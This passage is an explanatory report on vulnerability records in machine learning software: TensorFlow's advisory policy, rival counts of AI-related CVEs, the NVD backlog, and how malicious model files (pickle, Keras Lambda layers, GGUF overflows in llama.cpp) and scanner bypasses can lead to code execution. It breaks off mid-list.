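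Many of the 3,049 counted as vulnerabilities are probably ordinary bugs. The search words included "validate" and "dead code", and the automatic search was right in about 82% of cases on GitHub. Manual reading removed many false matches, but the researchers also interpreted "vulnerability" broadly. Their examples include a Keras change that avoids a division by zero during normalization and a PyTorch program that runs out of memory on GPUs of unequal power. They acknowledge that the labels may be subjective and that the search could have missed serious flaws.

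*Securing the AI Supply Chain* covers a much wider range of projects, using about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and from linked GitHub projects. A search for words such as "vulnerability" and "CVE" matched only about 1% of them. The researchers then trained a language model on several hundred hand-labelled discussions to recognize security topics, which raised the number found to 312,868, or 14%. Only 320 of these, about 0.1%, had links to CVE numbers.

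But most of the other 99.9% of discussions are probably not about unrecorded vulnerabilities. The study's definition covered accidental conditions as well as attacks, and in a sample of 753 discussions, the most common subject was incompatible files, libraries or hardware, which came up in 35%. While drawing that sample, the researchers also found that 13% of the discussions the model had selected were not about security. Without both groups, the share with CVE numbers would still be only about 0.2%. The larger problem is that the study counted discussions rather than flaws. Many people may discuss the same flaw, as they did when attackers planted cryptocurrency miners in the Ultralytics package, and a developer may discuss a known flaw without mentioning its CVE number. The study is good evidence that CVE records miss most of what developers worry about, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities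 are missing.

### Why did TensorFlow's count fall after 2022?

The 170 advisories from 2022 on TensorFlow's list form batches of roughly 59, 25, 59 and 27 when grouped by affected version. All 20 from 2023 cover versions up to 2.12.0. Publication had therefore slowed a little before it stopped abruptly.

The new definition is the best explanation for the sudden stop, since people kept reporting the same sorts of flaws. Only one of the 18 TensorFlow reports on huntr has a CVE number, and it dates from February 2022. Two reports from February 2024, of a floating-point exception in the BatchMatMul operator and a null pointer in `split_v`, were labelled "informative", although a floating-point exception in Conv2D had received an advisory in 2022. Huntr's labels do not include reasons, so some of the rejected reports may have been duplicates or mistakes.

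Newer fuzzers still find many bugs in the operators, which suggests that the easy flaws have not run out. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) describes FlashFuzz, which ran for eight hours on each function in the latest versions and found 22 new bugs in TensorFlow and 20 in PyTorch. The developers fixed eight of the 42. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), TransFuzz found 25 crashes in PyTorch 2.6, while the best of the older tools found seven.

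Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, searched specifically for memory errors in code that runs on the GPU. Their fuzzer works in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 45 rules for 13 operators by hand, which took two of them about a month. One rule concerns convolution, which slides a small grid called a kernel over an image: output size = (input size + 2 × padding − dilation × (kernel size − 1) − 1) ÷ stride + 1. Padding is the border added around the image, dilation the spacing of the kernel's points and stride the distance it moves each time.
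2. A program called Z3 finds numbers that satisfy the rules. An input of 128 with padding 1, dilation 1, kernel size 5 and stride 1, for example, gives an output of 126.
3. GPU-Fuzz picks one of these settings at random and forbids its current value, so Z3 has to find a different combination. The bans accumulate and push the search into unusual territory.
4. GPU-Fuzz runs each combination in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, another framework. An Nvidia tool watches for illegal memory accesses, including those that do not crash the program.

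The researchers found 13 new bugs, seven in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle. Seven of the 13 were incorrect memory accesses, and five of those, all in PyTorch, caused no visible error. Developers confirmed or fixed all but one. The researchers tested PyTorch 2.3.1, which was already old, so those results are weak evidence about current PyTorch. But they tested TensorFlow 2.20.0, which was released long after the advisories stopped, and both of its bugs were in Conv2D, a basic operator for image models.

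These bugs persist, but many would not count as vulnerabilities under TensorFlow's current test. One PyTorch error in the paper occurs when a model's output width is set to 67,108,607 columns. No sensible production model would use that setting, and an outsider who only supplies images could not change it. Li and colleagues still call the memory errors that their tool finds "severe security vulnerabilities".

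Some researchers moved on, including those at Baidu and Brown University, but Qihoo 360's team was still active when the list ended. The new definition may have driven researchers away, since CVE numbers are useful proof that a fuzzer works. TensorFlow's loss of users to PyTorch would also draw researchers to PyTorch, whose 24 records from 2025 fit that pattern. But a gradual loss of users would not end the list between one release and the next.

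Better code probably explains part of the fall in advisories. In the 2022 talk *Enhancing TensorFlow Security*, mihaimaruseac described how TensorFlow's developers used fuzzing and automated code changes to make the framework safer. Each repair also leaves one fewer flaw to find. But FlashFuzz found 22 new bugs, more than the 20 advisories of 2023, so better code cannot explain a count of zero. Measuring the effect of better code would require knowing how many reports the developers received each year, including those they rejected.

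### The case for a narrow definition, and the reply

TensorFlow's developers argue that anyone who supplies a model can already do what a memory error would let them do. A TensorFlow model can read and write files, send data over a network and start other programs. Fixing an overflow in one operator therefore does little to protect someone who runs a stranger's model without a sandbox. The developers also refuse to count crashes that a model causes as vulnerabilities, because models can exhaust a machine in many ways and the people running a server can limit requests or restart it automatically.

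Advisories also take work. Under the older policy, a "small security team" confirmed each flaw, judged its severity, warned affected services, wrote the advisory and tried to repair every release up to a year old. In 2021 it handled 200 advisories, or about four a week. Users also had to read them, and among so many crashes they could easily miss the few flaws that outsiders could exploit. The Linux kernel's developers nevertheless adopted a broader policy in 2024 and began to assign CVE numbers to nearly every fix that might matter for security.

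People do run strangers' models. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* reports that Hugging Face had 687,653 models with at least one like and one download in January 2025. It also reports 85 instances of unsafe deserialization in its sample, including repeated warnings from developers about pickle files. Google recommends converting models to a safe format before sharing them, but this protects users only if the publisher does it. TensorFlow's developers write that there are "no good ways to detect malicious models". A policy that declares malicious models out of scope gives little help to a user who has no way to recognize one and does not set up a sandbox.

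Numbering authorities do not always accept the maintainers' argument either. Tenable's *CVE-2024-3660* (2024) describes a Keras flaw that lets a malicious model run code with all the permissions of the application that loads it. The record appeared in April 2024 with a score of 9.8. On a strict view that models are programs, this is the normal result of running one. The opposing view is that people expect a model file to hold data, so software that runs code from it without warning has failed to protect them.

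Requiring a working exploit may also leave some exploitable flaws without an advisory. A short script may be enough to prove that an operator writes outside an array, but turning that error into control of a published Alphabet model can take far more skill and time. A finder who lacks either may report an ordinary bug instead, even if a better-equipped attacker could exploit the flaw.

The definition also does not clearly cover harmless models that receive malicious data. A 2023 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* describes a one-layer model that works normally until someone sends it an array with a dimension of zero, which crashes TensorFlow. The people who found the flaw argued that real systems could use such a model. The current policy excludes denial of service by a model, but here the data causes the crash, without corrupting memory. A company that lets the public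 send arrays to a similar model would have good reason to want an advisory, whatever TensorFlow's developers decided.

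## How fast are recorded vulnerabilities growing across all AI software?

A count of vulnerabilities across all AI software depends on how each project defines a vulnerability and on which products the counter considers AI. Two security companies, Trend Micro and Wallarm, have published such counts. Their totals for 2024 range from 439 to 1,583, and their growth rates for 2025 range from 35% to almost 400%.

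### Three tallies and why they disagree

In the largest tally, from Trend Micro's TrendAI, recorded AI vulnerabilities rose 34.6% in 2025, to 2,130. For *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched a database of 330,239 CVE records for keywords, then had a language model check the matches and sort them into eight categories. They found 6,086 AI-related records from 2018 to 2025.

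Trend Micro's earlier post, *Introducing ÆSIR* (January 2026), gives a much smaller total of 2,986 records that a language model had verified, with "over 450" in 2024 and "over 1,000" in 2025. The post describes this as 70% growth, although the number at least roughly doubled.

Both tallies used a language model as a check, so that step alone does not explain why one is twice the other, but GPU software might. Girnus and colleagues put 3,127 of their records in a category for GPUs and AI hardware, and leaving those out gives 2,959, almost the January total. But the yearly figures would still disagree, because 2024 would have about 835 records, nearly twice the January tally's figure for that year. The two counts probably differ in other ways too, such as how closely a product had to be connected with AI.

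Wallarm, which sells protection for APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), counted 439 AI-related CVE records in 2024, nearly all involving APIs. By its count, that was a rise of 1,025%, which implies only 39 in 2023. Girnus and colleagues counted 692 for 2023, and TensorFlow alone had 20 advisories that year.

A year later Wallarm's total was 2,185, but according to Security Boulevard's *Report Surfaces Higher Correlation Between API and AI Security* (2026), only 786 of these were also API vulnerabilities. That API-related part grew by about 80%, from roughly 435, so much of the fivefold rise in the total may come from a wider search. Wallarm also started from 67,058 published vulnerabilities, far more than the 48,000 or so CVE records of 2025, so it must have used other listings too.

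| Tally | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | 1,583 | 2,130 | 35% |
| Trend Micro, January 2026 | over 450 | over 1,000 | 70% as published |
| Wallarm | 439 | 2,185 | 398% |

The first and last tallies have nearly the same total for 2025, but they don't seem to contain the same flaws. For that year, Wallarm's *API ThreatStat Report 2026* (2026) counts 315 vulnerabilities related to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, while Girnus and colleagues count 95. Girnus and colleagues also assign seven records from before 2024 to MCP servers. These are probably classifier mistakes, because the protocol did not exist then.

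All these figures come from companies that sell protection against the flaws they count, which gives them a reason to prefer broad definitions. Trend Micro also adds to the count directly, crediting its own search tool with 21 CVEs since mid-2025, though two CVE numbers on its list appear twice. Its Zero Day Initiative runs the Pwn2Own hacking contest, which added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025. Girnus and colleagues expect the contest to bring more reports about model servers, as it did for earlier product categories.

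### AI software's share of all CVE records

The number of CVE records for all software has also been rising, so growth in AI records means little without that comparison. The table uses the yearly totals from Girnus and colleagues.

| Year | AI records | Change | All CVE records | Change | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 178 | | 18,672 | | 0.95% |
| 2019 | 201 | +13% | 19,200 | +3% | 1.05% |
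| 2020 | 194 | −3% | 19,776 | +3% | 0.98% |
| 2021 | 539 | +178% | 22,304 | +13% | 2.42% |
| 2022 | 569 | +6% | 26,491 | +19% | 2.15% |
| 2023 | 692 | +22% | 29,357 | +11% | 2.36% |
| 2024 | 1,583 | +129% | 40,844 | +39% | 3.88% |
| 2025 | 2,130 | +35% | 48,164 | +18% | 4.42% |

The number of vulnerability records for AI software grew 12-fold between 2018 and 2025, an average of about 43% a year. All vulnerability records grew 2.6-fold over the same period, or about 14% a year. Most of the difference arose in 2021 and 2024.

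TensorFlow's advisories rose by 166 in 2021, about half of the 345 additional AI records that year, and Qihoo 360 and Baidu found most of the TensorFlow flaws. Girnus and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call the jump artificial and attribute it to Google's audits of TensorFlow.

TensorFlow contributed almost nothing to the 2024 jump. Girnus and colleagues link the jump to new software for language models, but GPU records were the largest category. The Linux kernel developers' broader policy on CVE numbers, adopted that year, may also have contributed. The kernel contains drivers for several makes of GPU, and a keyword search could easily pick up records of flaws in those drivers.

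Growth slowed in 2025 by Girnus and colleagues' own figures, although they label the year "sustained acceleration." The tally rose by 891 records in 2024 and by 547 in 2025, and the AI share rose by 1.5 percentage points and then by about half a point. Researchers or developers usually report the flaws, though Girnus and colleagues also take the increase as a sign that attackers are paying more attention to AI.

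### Frameworks or newer software?

A record can belong to more than one of the eight categories, so the rows below add up to more than the total. Girnus and colleagues give yearly counts for only some categories. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the growth rates and forecasts they give for the others.

| Category | 2018–2025 | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and AI hardware | 3,127 | about 750 | about 910 | +22% |
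| Machine learning frameworks | 1,624 | about 315 | about 480 | +52% |
| Language model tools and applications | 1,243 | 419 | 756 | +80% |
| "AI model security" (mainly serving software) | 876 | about 195 | about 345 | +76% |
| Data pipelines | 755 | | | −11% |
| Agents | 363 | 74 | 263 | +255% |
| Supply chain | 114 | 26 | 52 | +100% |
| MCP servers | 102 | 0 | 95 | |

Newer software contributed most of the growth in 2025. Tools and applications for language models, such as vLLM and Langflow, gained 337 records, about twice as many as frameworks. Agents, programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions, gained 189.

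Even in the "frameworks" category, little of the growth comes from the best-known frameworks. PyTorch has 24 CVE numbers from 2025 and TensorFlow only a few, out of about 480 in the category. Girnus and colleagues also count MLflow as a framework, though it tracks training runs and stored models and is closer to orchestration software.

The GPU category is the largest, but it is a poor measure of vulnerabilities in machine learning software because it includes Nvidia's drivers, which are also used for games and ordinary graphics. Many of those flaws would have received CVE numbers even if nobody used GPUs for machine learning.

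### A study in which the peak is 2021

Vulnerabilities in the packages that language models depend on follow a very different curve. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected the code of 52 open-source language models and read its import statements, the lines that load other packages. They identified 482 Python packages, for which a database kept by the security company Snyk listed 890 known vulnerabilities. The yearly number rose from 78 in 2020 to 239 in 2021 and declined after that.

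TensorFlow accounts for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities recorded in 2021. Liu and colleagues link the surge to the spread of language models, but the count for the other packages fell from 44 in 2020 to 39 in 2021. They attribute the later decline to repairs in packages such as TensorFlow, but TensorFlow's developers also stopped counting many flaws as vulnerabilities.

The study's curve and TrendAI's can both be right because they cover different software. A model's own code imports frameworks and general-purpose packages, but rarely the programs used to serve the model or build agents with it, and GPU drivers are not Python packages. The study therefore misses most of the software behind the recent growth. It also includes a lot of software that has nothing to do with AI, such as Django (for building websites) and Ansible (for automating computer administration). Those two and TensorFlow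 are the three packages with the most vulnerabilities, and together they have 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities.

These totals include flaws in versions that none of the 52 models used. Liu and colleagues checked versions separately for the 33 models whose developers listed their requirements in a file. For 25 of those models, at least one requirement allowed a version with a known vulnerability.

The same study found that the median flaw had existed for 56.2 months before anyone published it, compared with 39 months for flaws in Python packages in general. TensorFlow may have inflated this figure. The study dated each flaw from the first affected version, but most of TensorFlow's 2021 advisories name only the version that fixed the problem, so a flaw introduced in 2020 would seem as old as TensorFlow itself. Still, a gap of several years is plausible for much of this code.

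### The surge of 2026

CVE records for all software in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives a count of 100,222 on 13 November from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and one of 97,664 the next morning from the tracking site CVE.ICU. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for all of 2025.

The pace increased during the year. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat researchers found 5,045 new vulnerabilities in January and 10,740 in August. Zero Day Clock, another tracking site, had 57,883 records for the first eight months. If Zero Day Clock counts the same way as CVE.ICU, almost 40,000 more arrived in the next eleven weeks, or about 16,000 a month.

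Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* describes a mid-year forecast by FIRST, an international association of security teams. By mid-November, the actual number was already about 50% higher than FIRST had forecast.

AI tools that search code for flaws are the main cause, by one expert's estimate. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that they account for "a majority of what we're seeing", according to Cornelißen. He can only estimate this because many CVE records omit how the flaw was found, and few name an AI developer. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 records, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a model for finding flaws in important software.

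That percentage greatly understates the role of AI. Many other researchers and companies use AI tools, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix vulnerabilities they find in their own products without disclosing them. Most of Anthropic's findings in open-source software are not public either. Its list had 37,966 findings in early November, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports leaves nearly 36,000, equal to three quarters of all CVE records from 2025.

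Some of those findings will never get a CVE number. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, declined to treat 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities. Later totals will therefore depend on how many flaws the tools find, how fast developers can check the reports, and how many they accept.

Changes in record-keeping also raised the total. GitHub and VulnCheck added records for old flaws, according to Help Net Security, and more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that numbering authorities were clearing backlogs and that many open-source projects were getting sustained attention for the first time. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) found that GitHub had issued almost six times as many CVE numbers by mid-May as in the same period of 2025. This affects machine learning software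 in particular, because GitHub assigns CVE numbers for TensorFlow and many other open-source projects.

The additional recorded flaws are less severe on average. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated critical roughly halved as the total grew, and VulnCheck reports that the share attackers exploit has held steady at 1.4%.

Girnus and colleagues used data they collected in January to forecast 2,800 to 3,600 records for AI software in 2026, including 550 to 750 for frameworks, 400 to 600 in the category that covers serving software, and 900 to 1,300 for language model tools. They also thought the AI share of all records might exceed 5%, but they assumed a total for all software far below 100,000. If the total were 100,000, 3,600 AI records would be only 3.6% of it, and the AI share would fall for the first time since 2022.

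AI software would have needed more than 4,400 records by mid-November to keep its 2025 share. That is possible, since the same tools also search AI software. But they search browsers, operating systems and other software as well, so the number of AI records could double in 2026 while their share fell slightly.

### What the NVD's change does to later statistics

The staff of the National Vulnerability Database began to build up a backlog in early 2024, before the surge began. They analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear it. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth of NIST said at a conference in April, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

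NIST's notice of 15 April 2026 blames the growth in submissions, which NIST puts at 263% between 2020 and 2025. The yearly totals from Girnus and colleagues rose by 144% over the same period, to 244% of the 2020 level, so NIST may have reported the 2025 total as a percentage of the 2020 total instead of the percentage increase.

NVD staff now give priority to three groups of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026): those in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that meets a US definition of critical. The NVD still lists all other records, but labels them "Lowest Priority" and does not schedule them for analysis. Unanalysed records from before March 2026 also went into the unscheduled group. Anyone can ask NIST by email to look at a particular record, and it will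 respond as its resources allow.

Total counts should not be affected, because no records disappear. Counts by product are more likely to be too low, because a search that relies on the NVD's standard product names will miss records without them. A researcher looking for every flaw in vLLM, for example, will also have to search the descriptions or use the product names that numbering authorities supply. Those names are not always consistent; the TensorFlow Serving flaw, for instance, is listed under two products.

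Severity statistics will also change, because NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the numbering authority has supplied one. The looping TensorFlow Lite flaw had scores from both GitHub and NIST, but a similar record today would usually have only GitHub's. If the authority gives no score, the record may have none. Already, 2,829 of the 6,086 records in TrendAI's tally lacked a CVSS version 3 score. Only 664 records listed the type of flaw, so Girnus and colleagues' ranking of flaw types, which puts cross-site scripting first, is based on about a ninth of their data.

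The records that get full analysis will not be a fair sample. A flaw in a framework that federal agencies use should qualify, and so should any flaw that CISA knows attackers have exploited. A flaw in a small MCP server or a new agent tool probably won't, although that is where the number of records is growing fastest. An average severity calculated from the analysed records alone will reflect the US government's priorities as well as the state of the software.

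Comparisons between years need to account for two breaks in the data, one in early 2024, when the backlog began, and one in April 2026. Using only the scores from numbering authorities would avoid part of the problem, but those authorities include the software's makers, who may judge their own flaws more leniently than NIST did.

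## How can an operator or a model file let an attacker in?

Many of the operator bugs that fuzzers find in TensorFlow and PyTorch start where Python calls C++. Python passes the arrays, their shapes and any settings to compiled code, and this is safe only if the operator's author added every necessary check.

Developers can easily miss a check on an operator's inputs. An operator may have a dozen inputs that are reasonable separately but impossible together, such as a kernel larger than the image it slides over. Some inputs are lists of positions, so a thorough check has to look at every element, which takes time in code written for speed. The Python function that people normally call may also check its inputs, but a saved TensorFlow model runs the operators directly and skips those checks. An operator with a missing check can therefore work for years in ordinary scripts and still fail on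 a model file.

### An integer overflow in numbers

Suppose an operator has to create an array with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, at one byte per element. The array needs 65,536 × 65,536 = 4,294,967,296 bytes, or 4 GiB. The largest number that fits in an unsigned 32-bit variable is one less, 4,294,967,295, so a variable of that type storing the size goes back to zero, like a car's mileage counter that has passed its highest reading.

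1. The code multiplies the two sizes and gets 0.
2. It asks for 0 bytes of memory. The request usually succeeds, and the code gets an address with almost no usable space behind it.
3. A loop then fills the array, writing each element at position row × 65,536 + column. The highest position is 4,294,967,295, which does fit in 32 bits, so nothing goes wrong in this calculation.
4. The writes land outside the reserved memory, on top of whatever the program keeps there.

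A test for a size of zero would catch this case but would miss the overflow if there were one more row. The true size would then be 4,295,032,832 bytes, but the variable would hold 65,536, which is enough for exactly one row. Signed variables, which can also hold negative numbers, overflow at about 2.1 billion. In a signed variable, 50,000 × 50,000 usually comes out as −1,794,967,296, which passes a test that the size is below some maximum.

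The reliable fix is to divide before multiplying. The code rejects the input if the number of rows is greater than the variable's maximum divided by the number of columns. Switching to 64-bit variables raises the limit to about 18 exabytes, far more than any computer's memory, but a file can specify an array of any size, so the multiplication can still overflow. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-33298* describes such an overflow in llama.cpp, a popular C++ program for running language models on one's own computer, which reads models in the GGUF format. A file with certain array dimensions makes llama.cpp calculate a size of, for instance, 4 MB when the true answer is in exabytes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43627* (2026) describes a 32-bit overflow in the same program, where unchecked multiplications cause it to reserve too little memory for a batch of text.

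### When does a memory error give an attacker control?

Some flaws, such as null pointer dereferences and divisions by zero, can normally only crash a program. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1886–b7445 Null Pointer Dereference DoS via llama-android.cpp* describes a null pointer flaw that lets a damaged or malicious model file crash an Android app, so its severity rating counts only harm to availability.

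Reading outside an array is less predictable. The program crashes if the operating system has not given it that memory. Otherwise it carries on with the wrong data, which may end up in its output and reveal something private.

Writing outside an array is the most dangerous, but even then a crash is often the more likely result. The loop in the example above tries to write 4 GiB and would probably soon reach memory that doesn't belong to the program. An attacker would much prefer a short write of bytes they can choose. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes such a write in llama.cpp, which reserves too little memory while reading a GGUF file and then copies past the end at least 528 bytes chosen by whoever made the file. If those bytes replace the address of a function that the program will call later, the program may jump to code of the attacker's choosing.

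Modern operating systems make this harder by loading code at random addresses and preventing data from running as code. An attacker therefore often needs a second flaw that leaks an address. Out-of-bounds reads can do this, which is one reason to take them seriously. The need for a second flaw also explains why advisories so often put words like "potentially" before "code execution".

### Models that contain programs

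A model file can also do harm without any memory error. Some TensorFlow operators read and write files, so a model that uses them can too. The security company HiddenLayer tested these operators in *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023). One of its models read a text file from the disk and returned the contents as its prediction, and another wrote a file to the disk. For services that return only a category, such as "cat", HiddenLayer built a model that leaked a file byte by byte through its answers to particular images.

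TensorFlow's operator for calling Python code does not work in a saved model, so the researchers could not put Python directly into a SavedModel. But a model can have much the same effect by overwriting a script that someone later runs. Google told HiddenLayer that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug and recommended a sandbox, in line with TensorFlow's policy of treating models as programs.

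Python's pickle format is riskier because its instructions run during loading, before anyone uses the model. Pickle was designed to save almost any Python object, including types not yet invented, so a pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object. The steps can store values, look up a function by name, and call it with those values. To rebuild an array, for example, a pickle names the function that creates arrays and supplies the size and type. A malicious pickle names a different function, such as one that runs system commands. The loader processes both files the same way, and the malicious one can still produce a working model, so the victim may notice nothing.

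PyTorch usually saves a model as an archive containing a pickle and blocks of raw numbers. Keras model files can also carry code. The older Keras format, HDF5, mostly holds data, but Keras lets programmers add a "Lambda" layer that consists of their own Python function. Keras saves the function's compiled code in the file, then decodes and runs it when someone loads the model. HiddenLayer found such a file on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, where somebody had uploaded it on Christmas Day 2022. Its code only printed the word "INFECTED", so it was probably a researcher's test of antivirus software.

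### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's developers added the `weights_only` setting in 2022. When it is on, PyTorch replaces Python's pickle reader with a stricter one that rejects any function not on an approved list. The list covers what a set of weights normally needs, such as arrays, dictionaries, numbers and text.

For more than two years the setting was off by default, so the simplest way to load a file was unsafe. Version 2.6, released in January 2025, turned it on by default. Old programs that load other kinds of objects now stop with an error, and the quickest fix is to turn the setting off.

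The restricted loader has had serious flaws too. One is CVE-2025-32434, the flaw that let a file run commands despite the setting. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, credits Ji'an Zhou with discovering it and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. PyTorch's developers fixed it in 2.6.0, nearly three months before the advisory appeared in April 2025, so people who had upgraded by then already had the fix.

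The second flaw, described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), lets a malicious file corrupt memory inside the restricted loader and possibly run code. A list of approved functions is therefore not enough if the code that enforces it is unsafe. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw. CISA, whose assessment MITRE includes, knew of no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, but that a successful one would give them total control.

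OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) gives the second flaw an 8.8, while the first has a 9.8 on the same version of the CVSS scale. The scores differ only because the scorers answered "no" for the first flaw and "yes" for the second on whether another person has to do something. The "no" is questionable, since both attacks need someone to load the attacker's file. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists a 9.3 from GitHub on version 4 of the scale, with the same questionable "no".

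### Keras's safe mode

Keras's developers began work in December 2022 on a safe mode that blocks Lambda layers from loading unless the programmer explicitly allows them. When HiddenLayer published its tests in May 2023, the newest Keras release was from November 2022, so the attack still worked on it.

Researchers later found several ways around safe mode, three of which have CVE numbers from 2025. In CVE-2025-1550, the configuration stored with a model could name almost any Python function in place of a layer, and Keras would call it during loading. In CVE-2025-9906, the model file could switch safe mode off while Keras was still loading it. In CVE-2025-9905, the simplest of the three, Keras ignored the safe mode setting without warning when loading files in the older HDF5 format.

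The developers fixed all three flaws, which arose because safe mode started as a ban on one dangerous feature in a loader that had other ways to reach Python functions. PyTorch's list of approved functions is a stronger design because it blocks any new function until someone adds it.

### Scanning files before loading them

A user who needs pickle files can scan them first. Picklescan, an open-source tool, reads a pickle's instructions without carrying them out and compares the functions they name with a list of dangerous ones. In December 2025 researchers at JFrog published three ways for a malicious PyTorch file to get past it:

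- **CVE-2025-10155:** Picklescan decided how to read a file partly from its extension. A plain pickle with an extension typical of PyTorch files sent it down the wrong path, and it failed to examine the contents.
- **CVE-2025-10156:** Picklescan gave up on an archive if a checksum inside it was wrong. PyTorch could load the same archive anyway.
- **CVE-2025-10157:** Picklescan looked for exact names of dangerous modules, and a function from a module's subdivision did not match, so the scan gave a milder verdict.

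Picklescan's developers had released a corrected version in September. The first two flaws arose because the scanner and the loader handled the same file differently, which could happen again whenever either program changes. The third flaw affects any list of forbidden functions, because Python and its add-on packages contain far more functions than anyone can review. A clean scan is some evidence that a file is harmless, but not enough to justify loading a stranger's pickle.

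### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem because it has no place for instructions. A file starts with the length of its header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers, so a program can read it without looking up any functions. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the format and its software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file cause code to run. The main software for reading these files is written in Rust, a language that automatically checks that positions in an array are within its bounds.

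This protects only the weights. Some models on Hugging Face also come with Python files that define their structure. If a programmer sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the widely used Transformers library downloads and runs those files, so loading a model with safe weights can still run a stranger's code.

A data-only format also needs a reader that can handle false information, as GGUF's history shows. The header of a GGUF file describes the arrays that follow, and llama.cpp uses those descriptions to decide how much memory to reserve. Willison, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, relays a report from early 2024 that the code did not check its input sufficiently and had several memory errors an attacker might exploit. The developers received the report on 23 January and released fixes six days later. The security tracker for the Linux distribution Debian lists five overflows in the GGUF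 library with 2024 CVE numbers.

OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes a later integer overflow in the function that reads the header. The developers fixed it in July 2025 but missed parts of the same source file, which led to the 528-byte overflow of March 2026. The exabyte flaw is another error of this type. The model files that exploit these flaws contain no instructions, but each might let an attacker run code.

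### The ten llama.cpp flaws from DEF CON

Ten more llama.cpp flaws got a lot of attention in August 2026, when researchers from the security company Cyera presented them at the DEF CON hacking conference. Tokarev and Itach (2026, *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*) audited three places where llama.cpp receives outside input: its Android interface, its web server and the header of GGUF files. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio use llama.cpp internally, so a flaw in it can affect people who have never heard of it.

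| How an attacker reaches the flaw | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| A saved-state file | 2 |
| A model file, through the old Android interface | 2 |
| A request to the web server | 3 |
| Function calls made by the app | 3 |

Only four of the ten involve a file, and none is in the GGUF reader, so they are weaker evidence about data-only formats than the overflows in that reader. But they show how a harmless-looking file can trigger errors elsewhere in a program.

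Two of the four involve saved state, the working data that llama.cpp can store on disk and reload later. In INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), a false element count makes the program write past the end of its memory. In OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026), the program reads past the end of an array and may reveal the data stored there. Both attacks require existing write access to the folder that holds the state files, which rules out most strangers but not another user of a shared machine.

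The two flaws that involve model files are in sample code for Android. One is the null pointer crash. The other, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-70638* (2026), is an overflow much like the one above. The code multiplies an item's size by a number that a model file can influence, and reserves too little memory.

An attacker can reach the three server flaws over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43628* (2026) describes how a request with an extreme value for one setting can crash the server for everyone using it. The other two, both scored 9.2, arise from an optional feature that unloads an idle model to save memory. A request that arrives just before the server unloads the model can then use memory the server has already released. Servers that don't use this feature are not at risk from these two flaws.

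INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) describes the first of these as allowing remote code execution, but the researchers, Tokarev and Itach, did not achieve that. In about one attempt in a hundred, they controlled an address that the server read from, and they stopped there. A full attack would also have to overcome the random placement of code in memory. They did get code to run through a similar timing flaw in the Android interface, where one part of an app releases memory while another is still using it. The developers had replaced that interface in December 2025, but many other projects had copied it.

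Getting the flaws listed and fixed was slow. The first report dates from July 2025, and llama.cpp's maintainers closed several of the advisories without a fix. MITRE did not assign CVE numbers despite months of requests, so the researchers turned to VulnCheck, which reserved them in May 2026. Five of the ten flaws were still present on 1 June, and Cyera published its own patches. The range of CVE numbers in Cyera's summary is slightly wrong. Debian lists three of the ten flaws as CVE-2026-70638 to CVE-2026-70640.

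### How many projects use models with known flaws?

All of these protections depend on developers using them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens to models after a scanner has publicly flagged them as unsafe. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, for unsafe loading, hidden changes to a model's structure, or dangerous operations when the model runs. They then worked in four steps:

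1. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name and downloaded the files that contained it. They also looked for software packages, other models and web apps based on the flagged models.
2. They kept only Python files that were not tests, which left 1,156 files in 817 projects.
3. They converted each file into a graph of how data moves through the code, and had a program search the graphs for recurring patterns that start at the model's name.
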